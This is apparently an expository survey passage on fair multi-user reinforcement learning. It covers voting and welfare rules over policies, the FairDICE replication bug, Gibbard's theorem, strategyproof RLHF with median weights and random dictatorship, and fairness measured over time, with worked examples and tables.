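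These voting rules always have a winner, but the winner can be hard to compute. Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. With a threshold of 1, even a reasonable approximation is hard to compute in the worst case. The problem is easy for thresholds up to 1/e, because everyone can approve the same policy. The complexity of the Borda version is an open question. A *q*-quantile fair policy achieves at least a fraction *q* of the best Borda score, since each user contributes at least *q* out of a maximum of 1.

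### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at each step. An unchecked warehouse may go from normal to risky, and from risky to having an incident. Each simulated user cares about certain warehouses and loses between 100 and 250 points for an incident there, multiplied by a personal scale. With five users, the scales could range from 0.25 to 5. The researchers estimated ranks from 500,000 random policies per case and averaged the results over ten cases.

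They then rescaled each user's return to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the Gini index and Nash welfare. The Gini index is 0 when all users do equally well. Nash welfare, defined here as the geometric mean of the returns, is better when higher.

| Rule | Gini, 5 users with one warehouse each | Nash welfare, same users | Gini, 10 users with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare, same users |
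|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, threshold 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, threshold 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

When each user cared about a different warehouse, maximizing the sum meant almost ignoring one of the five. Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both settings, although Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare with ten users.

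However, the comparison puts the sum and the minimum at a disadvantage, because both rules used the original scales but the researchers judged the results after removing them. If a user with a scale of 5 loses 20 times as much from an incident as a user with a scale of 0.25, an inspector may be right to concentrate on the first user's warehouse. If the scales are arbitrary, it would have been fairer to compare voting with the sum of the rescaled returns, which the researchers did not include. The experiment therefore shows that arbitrary scales can make a welfare function perform badly, but not that voting is better than a welfare function with sensible scales.

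### A portfolio of welfare functions

A designer who trusts the scales still has to choose a welfare function. The sum, product and minimum all belong to one family, the generalised *p*-means:

Mₚ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1 this is the average, which ranks policies the same way as the sum. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them the same way as the product, and as *p* approaches minus infinity it becomes the minimum. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that for every *p* below 1 the function satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving some return from a better-off user to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, counts as an improvement.

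For the four dinner policies in the first table, B is best when *p* is below about −1.6, C between −1.6 and 0.73, and A above 0.73. Few people could say whether their idea of fairness corresponds to a *p* of −1 or −2. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, therefore compute a small portfolio of policies and leave the final choice to people. An α-approximate portfolio contains, for every *p* up to 1, a policy that achieves at least a fraction α of the highest possible welfare for that *p*. Policy C alone is a portfolio with α = 0.75, because its worst case is the minimum, where it scores 3 and B scores 4.

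The algorithm starts at p₀ = −ln *N* / ln(1/α), where *N* is the number of users. There, the *p*-mean is so close to the minimum that the best policy for p₀ is good enough for every lower *p*. The algorithm then uses binary search to find a higher *p* up to which the same policy remains good enough, adds the best policy for that *p*, and repeats this until *p* reaches 1. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This bound does not depend on the number of users, but it requires all rewards to be positive.

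Kim, Moondra and colleagues tried the method on a simulated taxi with four routes, on aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that runs health programmes for mothers by telephone. ARMMAN's staff can call only some of the women each week, and the reward functions gave priority to different social groups. In all three cases the algorithm chose from policies trained beforehand. For disaster aid, one policy achieved at least 71 per cent of the best available welfare at every *p* tested, two achieved 90 per cent, and four achieved 99.8 per cent. Four policies trained for randomly chosen values of *p* averaged 89 per cent. For the health calls, two policies achieved 98 per cent.

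The taxi results were less regular. A portfolio of three policies achieved 97 per cent but one of eight achieved only 87, which the researchers attribute to randomness in training. The theorem assumes that one can find the best policy for each *p*, but reinforcement learning does not guarantee this. The search also takes a lot of computation. A portfolio of seven policies for the health calls required 69 optimisations, while a simpler method reached 99 per cent with only seven optimisations.

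### Learning a fair policy from recorded data

Finding the best policy for even one welfare function can be difficult, especially if the agent has to learn from records because experimenting would be costly or dangerous. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem using the occupancy polytope. Each user's return is linear on the polytope, so maximising a concave welfare function, such as the sum of the logarithms of the returns, is a convex optimisation problem. Any local maximum is therefore also a global maximum, and standard methods solve such problems well.

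In their smallest example, action 1 is worth 1 to user A and 4 to user B, and action 2 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. The product of expected returns is highest when the agent takes action 1 with probability 7/12, which gives A about 1.83 and B 2.75. The optimisation also gives each user a weight of 1 divided by that user's return, so the user with less gets a higher weight. With these weights, however, the weighted sum is 2 for either action, so every policy ties and even the right weights don't identify the right policy, as in the bargaining example with Alice and Bob.

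FairDICE avoids the tie by subtracting a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. The penalty makes the best policy unique, and maximising the weighted sum with the same penalty then gives the same policy. A parameter β sets the penalty's strength. If β is too high, the agent imitates the recorded behaviour, and if it is too low, the agent relies on situations it has little data about.

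In one test, an agent moves through four rooms and can reach one of three goals, each rewarding a different objective. The data came from 300 runs of random movement. Maximising the sum of returns sent the agent to the nearest goal. Maximising the product instead reduced the sum only from 0.086 to 0.082 and raised Jain's fairness index (1 when all returns are equal) from 0.50 to 0.996.

Kim, Lee and colleagues also reported strong results on simulated walking robots that had to balance aims such as speed and low energy use. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that a programming error had invalidated these results. The algorithm is supposed to give more weight to recorded actions that improve welfare, but the code gave every action the same weight, so the program was only imitating the records. Kim, Lee and colleagues confirmed this. The error did not affect the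 four-room test.

With the error corrected, FairDICE could learn fair policies that imitation could not, and it showed promise in a simulated society with 100 separate rewards. But its performance depended strongly on β, and Adema and colleagues found no clear pattern for choosing β. Designers normally set such a parameter by trying out policies, which learning from records is meant to avoid. The episode also casts doubt on the walking benchmark, since plain imitation had looked competitive on it with methods that searched through dozens of weightings.

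### Generalised Gini welfare

Another way to favour users with low returns is to attach the weights to ranks instead of people. Generalised Gini welfare sorts the returns from lowest to highest and sums them with decreasing weights, so the worst-off user always gets the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, policy A is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 to the couple, B is worth 4 and C is worth 4.2. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopts this function because it satisfies Pareto optimality, equal treatment of users in the same situation, and the Pigou–Dalton principle. Putting all the weight on the first rank gives the minimum return, as *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

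In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train one neural network to provide a fair policy for any choice of weights. They argue that the search can stay within the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that maximise some ordinary weighted sum. This is true only if the set includes lotteries between policies, which Critch's theorem also requires. Without lotteries, Gini weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would select returns of (4, 4) over (10, 0) and (0, 10), but no ordinary weighted sum would.

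They also prove, in two other propositions, that policies which randomise, or which remember the rewards so far, can do at least as well as policies that don't. This is a weak result, since the larger class of policies includes the smaller one. Memory can't improve on randomising when the welfare function applies to expected returns, because for any policy with memory, there is a policy without memory that has the same occupancy measure and therefore gives everyone the same expected return. Memory can help if the function applies to the returns realised in each run.

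Siddique, Li and Cao compared three versions of their method with three existing algorithms in simulations of wildlife conservation, resource gathering and online advertising. Their versions had the highest Gini welfare in all three, and the version with both memory and randomness did best. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because the existing algorithms were not designed to maximise Gini welfare. On hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of policies covers, the best version clearly beat the best existing algorithm in resource gathering, 24.4 to 17.5. In advertising the scores were 10.62 and 10.55, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

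Retraining an agent may be impractical once a company has deployed it. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the trained policy unchanged and multiplies its action probabilities by scores from a second, smaller network, which estimates each action's effect on Gini welfare. The paper reports large gains in fairness with little loss of performance on the original task. The method still requires a separate reward signal for every user while the agent is running.

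### Choosing between ranks and scales

Voting keeps arbitrary reward scales from affecting the outcome, but it also discards real differences in how much users have at stake. If cooking smells gave the two housemates who prefer cleaning severe migraines, and their true rewards were 100 times larger than everyone else's, the robot would still cook 3/11 of the time under the Borda version and a third of the time under max-quantile. The ranks reflect how close a user's second choice is to their first, but not whether one user loses more than another. The warehouse experiment cannot show how much welfare is lost as a result, because its measures also leave out these differences.

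Ranks based on volume depend on the designer's arbitrary choice of how to list the actions, much as a sum depends on the users' scales. If the designer of the housemates' robot lists gardening as two actions, one for the front garden and one for the back, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron and the volumes change. Under max-quantile, the share of time spent cooking then falls from 33 to 28 per cent, although nobody's preferences have changed and the robot never gardens.

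The better method depends on where the numbers come from. Vaccine doses, waiting times and sums of money have shared units, so a welfare function can use them directly, although a given sum may matter more to a poor user than to a rich one. Rewards inferred from behaviour have no common unit, so ranks are safer. The same choice arises in RLHF, which *Differential Voting* (2026) describes as an implicit form of voting. If the designer knows that some users face much greater harm than others but cannot measure it exactly, a sensible compromise would be to guarantee those users a minimum return and use ranks for everything else.

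Most of these experiments provide little evidence about actual users. The "users" in the conservation, resource and advertising simulations are two species, three kinds of resource and seven products, and those in the walking tests are aims such as speed. These simulations therefore cannot show whether people would feel that the agent had misunderstood their preferences or that the Gini weights were unfair. Even the health study used existing data and did not test whether staff could choose sensibly from a portfolio or whether the women would accept the result. The simulations are small. Alamdari and colleagues write that their rules need better algorithms to go beyond thousands of users, states and actions, and they assume that the designer already knows how the environment works. All the experiments gave the agent the users' true rewards, so no simulated user could gain by exaggerating.

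## Theorems on misreporting, and limits on who may communicate with whom

Users who know how an agent combines their reports can often gain by lying. Suppose Ana and Ben's robot can serve dinner at six, half past six or seven. Ana values these times at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The robot asks each of them to divide one point among the three times and picks the time with the highest total. If both are honest, half past six wins with 0.8. If Ana instead puts her whole point on six, six wins with 1, and her true return rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Ben can do the same with seven.

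| | Ben is honest | Ben exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | Half past six: 0.4 each | Seven: Ana 0, Ben 0.6 |
| Ana exaggerates | Six: Ana 0.6, Ben 0 | Coin toss between six and seven: 0.3 each on average |

Ana does better by exaggerating whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. If both exaggerate, they get 0.3 each, but they would have gotten 0.4 each if both had been honest. Putting everyone on the same scale doesn't prevent this, because each report already adds up to 1.

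Users can gain from other kinds of lies under other welfare functions. An agent that maximises the minimum return chooses B from the four dinner policies in the first table. If Ana halves all her stated returns, she appears worse off than she is, and the agent chooses C, which raises her true return from 4 to 7.

### Gibbard's theorem

No formula for combining users' reported preferences removes the incentive to misreport in general. A procedure is straightforward if every user, whatever their preferences, has a strategy that is best no matter what the others do. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that a procedure that doesn't use chance and can lead to three or more results is straightforward only if one user dictates the result. The theorem covers any procedure in which people's moves determine a result, including offers and counteroffers, so designers can't avoid it by replacing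 aggregation with negotiation.

In 1978 Gibbard extended the theorem, under a technical condition, to procedures that use chance. The straightforward ones are lotteries over procedures in which either one user decides alone or only two results are possible. For the five housemates, the robot could draw one of them at random and do that person's favourite chore, so it would cook with probability 3/5. The Borda count is not straightforward, because one of the three people who prefer cooking could turn cleaning's 7 to 6 win into a tie by ranking cleaning last.

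Gibbard's theorem assumes that users may have any preferences and that their moves have no consequences apart from the result. Designers can look for situations where one of these assumptions fails. For example, if housemates are choosing a room temperature and each prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal, choosing the median of their stated ideals is strategyproof. With ideals of 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the third housemate could raise the average to 23 by claiming an ideal of 31, but the median would stay at 20.

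### Learning from users' actions

Lying can also hurt the user who lies if the agent learns from what users do. An assistance game is a model of one person and one robot that both aim to maximise the person's reward. The robot does not know this reward at first and learns about it from the person's behaviour, so the person benefits from teaching it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different rewards and a robot that maximises the sum. Each person cares only about their own reward, so they may gain by teaching the robot something false.

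In a demonstration on a small grid, two simulated people each showed the robot a route. The robot used inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards that would explain their routes. When the two people had similar tastes, the second did best by showing their own favourite route. When their tastes conflicted, a program found a different route that misled the robot to the second person's advantage.

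In the bandit version of the game, each user chooses an action several times and receives their own reward each time. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards, and then takes one action that affects everyone. To mislead the robot, a user has to give up some of the reward from their own choices.

Suppose a robot treats each user's most frequent choice as a vote and takes the action with the most votes. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for any number of users, honesty is best whatever the other users do if each user has more than 2*C*/ε turns, where *C* is an upper limit on the value of a user's favourite action and ε is a lower limit on the gap between the favourite and the next best. For example, if a user values their favourite action at 0.6 and the next best at 0.4, the user needs more than six turns. Each false choice loses the user at least 0.2, and the robot's action is worth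 at most 0.6 to them. With seven turns, changing their vote requires at least four false choices, which lose them at least 0.8, more than they could gain from the robot's action.

This rule has no dictator and allows more than two results, but Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule it out because the users' choices have consequences of their own. The protection against misreporting weakens as the robot does more for its users. If the robot were going to repeat its chosen action 100 times, each user would first need more than 600 turns.

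### The collegial condition

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper with the same main title, extend this idea to tasks with many steps. User *i* chooses a demonstration τᵢ to maximise

β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τ₁, …, τₙ))]

Here Rᵢ(τᵢ) is the reward that the user gets directly from the demonstration, *g* is the robot's way of choosing its behaviour after seeing all the demonstrations, and β is the weight of the direct reward. If β is large, users earn much of their reward through their own work, and the paper calls this setting collegial.

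Suppose all rewards are whole numbers between 0 and *M*. The paper proves that if β is greater than *M*, every procedure *g* is straightforward. A user who demonstrates anything worse than their favourite behaviour loses at least one unit of direct reward, which is weighted by β, and can gain at most *M* from the robot in return. The paper defines *M* as the limit for a single step, but in a task with many steps, one misleading step in the demonstration could change everything the robot does later. The argument then needs a limit on the total reward from the robot's whole run.

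Smaller values of β still help discourage lying. For example, suppose three users vote among three options, the most popular option wins, and ties are broken at random. One user values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for the second and third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average to that user, while a vote for the second option secures 0.4, so lying gains about 0.07. If the vote is itself an action whose reward counts as much as the robot's (β = 1), lying also loses the user 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is more than it gains. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that for three voters and three options, a third of all possible sets of values give a user some reason to vote strategically when β is 0, but only a ninth do when β is 1. In their grid simulation, however, the strategic user became honest only when β exceeded about 100.

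They apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that pranksters trained to make racist comments within 24 hours. They think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences. That is plausible, but people would also be less willing to express honest opinions that their employers dislike.

### A median rule for RLHF

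The people who compare answers for RLHF, called labelers, usually get nothing from the comparison itself, so they lose nothing by lying. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two labelers. Labeler 1 cares only about one feature of an answer, and labeler 2 only about a second. Answer *a* scores 1/2 on both features, and answer *b* scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. With honest reports, *a* has a total value of 1 and *b* of 3/4, so the model learns to give *a*. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the total for *a* falls to 1/2 and the model learns to give *b* instead. Labeler 1 then gets 3/4 rather than 1/2, and labeler 2 gets nothing. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues also prove that under an existing method for maximising the sum, one labeler's lying can in the worst case eliminate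 almost all the welfare that honest reports would have produced.

Complete protection against misreporting can also reduce welfare. With *k* labelers and no restriction on the problem, any strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. The proof uses a close relative of Gibbard's theorem. A strategyproof method must either follow one labeler, whom all the others may oppose, or choose between two fixed answers, which may both be nearly worthless.

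Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that leaves a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much weight each labeler gives to each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and searches for the policy with the highest return under these medians. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each policy by its worst case over a range of plausible weights for each labeler. Extreme reports have little effect on a median. If three labelers give brevity weights of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the median remains 0.3 even if the third labeler claims a weight of 50.

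The guarantee requires that policies can change each feature independently of the others. The example with two answers violates this condition because more of the first feature always means less of the second. When the condition holds, a labeler can gain at most an amount proportional to κ√(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic terms. Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is small if those comparisons provide good information about every possible policy. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler halves this limit.

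The welfare loss is at most proportional to √(*d*/*k*) + κ\**k*√(*d*/*n*), where κ\* is like κ but concerns only the best policy. Increasing the number of labelers, *k*, shrinks the first term but increases the second, so the number of comparisons per labeler, *n*, must grow faster than *k*² for the bound to approach zero.

The first term also depends on the median being close to the average in a large group, which may not be true when a minority cares much more than the majority. If 60 per cent of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 3, the average is 0.6 and the median is −1, however many labelers there are. The median rule would then penalize the feature even though the feature increases total welfare.

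### Voting on each query, and random dictatorship

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume that the designer already has everyone's reported preferences and ask which rules for combining them are strategyproof. They study an AI system that faces many queries, each with two possible answers. A person's welfare is the sum of what they gain or lose on each query. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite result from a menu that depends only on other people's reports.

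One family of such rules holds a separate vote on each query, and an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Each vote records only which answer a user prefers, so users cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. A false vote on one query cannot help a user on another, because welfare is a sum over queries. Gibbard's theorem does not rule out such votes, because each query has only two answers.

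Random dictatorship belongs to this family. It picks one person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and does what that person wants. Answering each query in proportion to the votes gives everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, and a designer can build this into a single model, exactly or as closely as desired.

In the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all the welfare that maximising the sum would achieve. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on four datasets of real people's choices. In the table, the majority margin is 1 if everyone agrees on every query and 0 if opinion is always evenly split. The last column gives the share of a person's held-out choices that the fitted preferences predicted correctly.

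| Subject of the choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss was largest where people disagreed most. However, the fitted preferences for the trolley problems predicted choices only slightly better than guessing, and the food data came from 19 people. The method also treats people who choose consistently as if they care more, so the percentages depend on comparing how much different people care, which is as doubtful here as in any other sum of people's returns.

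The same paper shows when labelers can gain by exaggerating their preferences in ordinary RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler who weakly prefers an answer, and would honestly choose it 60 per cent of the time, can gain by choosing it every time. In a group of ten, this raises the answer's overall rate by four percentage points. If all labelers always choose the answer they prefer, however slightly, they cannot exaggerate any further, and RLHF becomes a strategyproof vote.

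This result assumes that the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, and that the model keeps choosing answers at random, with probabilities based on its scores. A model that always gives its highest-scoring answer is closer to the Borda count, under which a housemate could gain by ranking cleaning last.

### The agent-user channel

In the dinner example, the robot can learn from free statements, comparisons and demonstrations. If Ana and Ben state how much they value each time, the robot has all the information it needs to choose half past six, but both of them gain by exaggerating.

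Comparisons don't show how strong users' preferences are. Ana prefers six, then half past six, then seven, while Ben has the opposite order, so every vote between two times is a tie. The votes would be the same if each user valued their favourite time at 0.8 and half past six at 0.2, but then six and seven would each have a higher total value than half past six. The robot could estimate strength by repeating each question and seeing how often the answers vary, but this would again reward users for sounding more certain than they are.

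Users give something up when they fake a demonstration, but demonstrations show only what each user likes best. Ana would cook at six and Ben at seven, so the robot would never learn that half past six was a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues make this point with the same values. The bandit paper proves that with several users, the robot's total loss can keep growing in proportion to time even if everyone demonstrates their favourite action perfectly, whereas this does not happen with one user.

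Both papers propose a remedy in which the robot rewards each user only once for each action. The robot may stop at any time, so users have a reason to take their favourite action first, then their second favourite, and so on, which reveals their whole ranking. An action earns 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third, and the robot then chooses at random, with probabilities that depend partly on these points. With *M* actions, the best possible welfare is at most a constant multiple of √(*M* log *M*) times what the robot achieves on average. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the method does poorly in the dinner example, where the robot chooses half past six only about 30 per cent of the time if Ana and Ben reveal their full rankings.

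The robot would do better to ask them whether they prefer half past six or a coin toss between six and seven. Both prefer half past six, by 0.4 to 0.3. If the robot serves dinner at half past six only when both agree and otherwise tosses the coin, neither gains by lying, since there are only two possible results. But the robot has to know which compromise to offer, and if it chose one from their earlier statements, they would have a reason to distort those statements.

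### The user-user channel

The guarantees above cover one user lying while the others' reports stay the same. Applying the same models to groups shows what can happen when users watch each other or make deals.

Isolating users from one another prevents only the lies that require knowledge of the others. In the vote among three options, voting for one's second favourite helps only if the other users have voted in a certain way, so lying is risky for someone who can't see their votes. In the dinner example, isolation doesn't help, because exaggerating benefits a user whatever the other person does.

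Letting users see each other's choices does no harm under a strategyproof rule, since no user can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Under the Borda count, it can start a chain of lies. The three housemates who want the robot to cook see cleaning in the lead and rank it last, which puts cooking ahead with 6 points to gardening's 5 and cleaning's 4. The other two like cooking least, so they respond by ranking gardening first. Gardening then beats cooking by 7 points to 6, although it was nobody's true first choice and three people liked it least.

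Open discussion would let Ana and Ben discover that half past six suits them both. They could promise to report honestly, but each would still gain by breaking the promise. A binding agreement would solve this problem and raise each of their returns from 0.3 to 0.4. It would also help under random dictatorship, where honest reports give each an average of 0.3 and an agreement to name half past six gives each 0.4.

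An agreement among some users can harm those it leaves out. Suppose Ana and Ben take in a lodger, and the robot holds separate majority votes on whether to vacuum before eight and whether to run the dryer at night. Ana gains 5 from early vacuuming and loses 1 from the dryer. Ben loses 1 from the vacuuming and gains 5 from the dryer. The lodger loses 5 from each. If all three vote honestly, both proposals fail two to one. But if Ana and Ben agree to support each other's proposal, both pass. Ana and Ben then gain 4 each, the lodger loses 10, and total welfare falls by 2.

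So voting on each query is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups. The median rule for RLHF has the same weakness, because Ana and Ben control the median on both questions if they report together. But such trades are not always harmful. If the lodger lost only 1 from each proposal, the same trade would raise total welfare by 6, because it would reflect how strongly people hold their preferences, which the votes don't record. The robot cannot tell from the votes whether a trade raises or lowers total welfare.

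Random dictatorship limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If Ana and Ben both report that they want both proposals, the lodger's expected loss doubles from 3.3 to 6.7, but the lodger still has a one in three chance of deciding. Taking the median works for a single setting, such as room temperature, and resists misreporting better. To raise the median, someone whose ideal is at or below it would have to report a higher ideal, which would leave that person worse off.

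Costly demonstrations also deter collusion as long as users don't pay each other. If each user would lose more by lying than they could gain from the robot's later action, they would still lose by lying as a group. Payments can make lying worthwhile. Suppose a false demonstration costs one user 0.8, and three friends would each gain 0.5 from the robot's changed behaviour. If each friend pays the liar 0.3, all four come out ahead.

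Keeping users apart makes such deals harder, but it can also leave the users worse off. Ana and Ben get a total of 0.6 if they exaggerate in isolation and 0.8 if they can make a binding agreement, so isolation reduces their total by a quarter. Isolated users also cannot correct each other's mistakes. The two people in Mongin's urn example could have corrected theirs by comparing what they had drawn. Private sessions and access control can hide one user's messages from another, but they cannot stop users who meet in person from talking.

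For a household, it therefore makes more sense to allow discussion, perhaps with a mediator, and have the robot carry out only agreements that everyone affected has accepted. In the example with the lodger, this would block the trade unless Ana and Ben offered the lodger something in return. A company collecting comparisons from thousands of strangers cannot ask everyone to approve every deal, so it has more reason to collect the reports separately and use a rule, such as random dictatorship, that limits a group's influence to its share of the users.

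## Simulations of optimality and fairness over time

Once users agree on a rule, the agent may have to apply it for months, and the best rule for one decision may not be the best for the whole period. Whether optimality is static or dynamic depends on three questions.

| Question | Static answer | Dynamic answer |
|---|---|---|
| When does the designer measure welfare? | Once, at the end or as an average over runs | At several points during a run |
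| Does the agent remember who has benefited? | No | Yes |
| Do the users' preferences change? | No | Yes |

A designer can combine these answers freely. For example, a robot can record how much each user has benefited, even if the users' preferences never change. The weights in Critch's agent shift over time towards the user who predicts better, but they don't depend on who has benefited so far.

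### Expected and realised welfare

A designer who measures welfare only once still has to decide whether to apply the welfare function *W* to the users' average returns or to their returns in each run. For two users with returns G₁ and G₂, the two measures are:

Welfare of expected returns: W(E[G₁], E[G₂])

Expected welfare of realised returns: E[W(G₁, G₂)]

In the earlier example of ten evenings, using a single coin toss to decide all ten scored as high as alternating between the owners under the product of expected returns, but it scores zero under the expected product of realised returns.

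Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, call the two measures scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. They recommend the first when users care about the average over many runs and the second when each run matters by itself. For example, the first suits a commuter who has a monthly travel budget and must be on time for at least 75 per cent of trips, and the second suits one who can never be late. The two measures are the same for a weighted sum, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values.

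When each run affects different people, average returns can hide unfair outcomes within runs. If a company sold the robot to 1,000 couples and every robot tossed the coin, the average returns would be about 5 and 5, but one owner in every home would get nothing. The product of realised returns, however, does not measure whether a lottery is fair. If Ana and Ben both want to take the robot on holiday and only one can, this product is zero whether the robot tosses a coin or always goes with Ana, while the product of expected returns is higher with the coin toss.

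Harsanyi's theorem excludes both the product of expected returns and the expected product, but because of different assumptions. The expected product ranks alternating above the coin toss, whereas Harsanyi's observer would have to be indifferent because both owners expect five evenings from either plan.

### The ride-sharing example

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) studies the expected welfare of realised returns. Its example is a robot taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left before it must recharge. A ride within A or within B takes one step and earns 1 for that neighbourhood. Driving from A to B also takes one step but earns nothing. Staying in A gives returns of (3, 0) for A and B, serving A once and then B once gives (1, 1), and going straight to B gives (0, 2).

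No weighted sum of the returns selects the balanced plan. If A has weight *w* and B has 1 − *w*, the balanced plan scores 1 and the other two score 3*w* and 2(1 − *w*). The balanced plan is best only if *w* is at most 1/3 and at least 1/2, which is impossible. Maximizing the product of the returns does select it, because the product is 1 for the balanced plan and 0 for the other two.

The choice of measure also affects which plan the agent chooses here. A taxi that chose (3, 0) with probability 0.4 and (0, 2) otherwise would earn an average of 1.2 for each neighbourhood, which is better for both than the balanced plan. An agent that maximises the product of expected returns would therefore choose randomly between the two extreme plans, and on each run one neighbourhood would get no rides.

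To follow the balanced plan, the taxi must pick up a passenger in A at the first step and leave A at the second. A policy that depends only on the taxi's location cannot do this reliably. If the taxi chooses randomly between picking up a passenger and leaving whenever it is in A, it serves both neighbourhoods at most a quarter of the time.

An agent could solve this problem with only a clock, but other problems require a record of past rewards. Suppose an agent can finish a run by adding either (1, 1) or (10, 0) to the two users' returns. If neither user has received anything yet, the first option gives the higher product of returns, 1 rather than 0. If the second user already has 10, the first option gives (1, 11), with a product of 11, and the second gives (10, 10), with a product of 100. The best choice differs even though the agent's situation and options are the same in both cases.

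Peng and colleagues prove that the agent needs to know only the current state *s*, each user's total so far, and the number of steps left, *t*. The order in which the rewards arrived doesn't matter. Without discounting, the highest expected welfare the agent can reach is

V(s, r, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, r + R(s, a), t − 1)

where *r* lists the users' totals so far and V(*s*, *r*, 0) = W(*r*). The agent works backwards from the end, as in Critch's recursion. To keep the number of possible totals manageable, the algorithm, called RAVI, rounds them down to a grid. With 100 steps and rounding to whole units, there are up to 10,000 combinations of totals for two users but 10 billion for five. The method is therefore practical only for a few users.

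In a simulation, a taxi had 100 steps to deliver passengers from two to five queues on a 15 × 15 grid. Each queue counted as one user. The table gives the Nash welfare, here the geometric mean of the returns, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Two queues | Five queues |
|---|---|---|
| RAVI | 7.56 | 2.31 |
| Fixed turns, with the best policy for one queue at a time | 6.41 | 0 |
| Welfare Q-learning, which also tracks past rewards | 5.34 | 1.18 |
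| Sum with equal weights | 0 | 0 |

With five queues, fixed turns lasted only 20 steps each, and some queue always ended with nothing. RAVI had the highest score in 17 of the 20 combinations of welfare function and number of queues. One of its three losses was on the minimum return with two queues, where it scored 3.00 and fixed turns scored 4.07. When RAVI instead maximised the *p*-mean with *p* = −10, which is close to the minimum, it scored 5.28, which requires both queues to have got at least 4.9. So RAVI missed a policy with a much higher minimum than the one it chose. Peng and colleagues used coarser rounding than their guarantee requires, and RAVI can then fall well short of the best policy, as it did here. The environment was also deterministic, so the experiment did not test how well RAVI handles chance events.

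### Fairness at several points in time

RAVI applies the welfare function once, at the end of a run. In their paper on fairness over time, Alamdari and colleagues let the designer choose other moments. A status function records how well each user has done so far, for example by counting the vaccine doses a country has received. An aggregation function turns these records into a fairness score, and the designer decides when to apply it:

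- Long-term fairness is the score at the end of the run.
- Periodic fairness combines the scores at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness combines the scores at every step.
- Bounded fairness combines the scores at moments that meet a stated condition, such as the delivery of another million doses.

The earlier vaccine example compared supplying one country first with supplying both at the same rate. Suppose the designer scores each moment by the smaller of the two countries' totals so far, then adds up the scores. The results, in thousands of doses, are as follows.

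| When the designer assesses fairness | One country first | Both countries together |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 40 | 40 |
| Every two months | 0 + 40 = 40 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| Every month | 0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 60 | 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 |
| When 60,000 doses have arrived | 20 | 30 |

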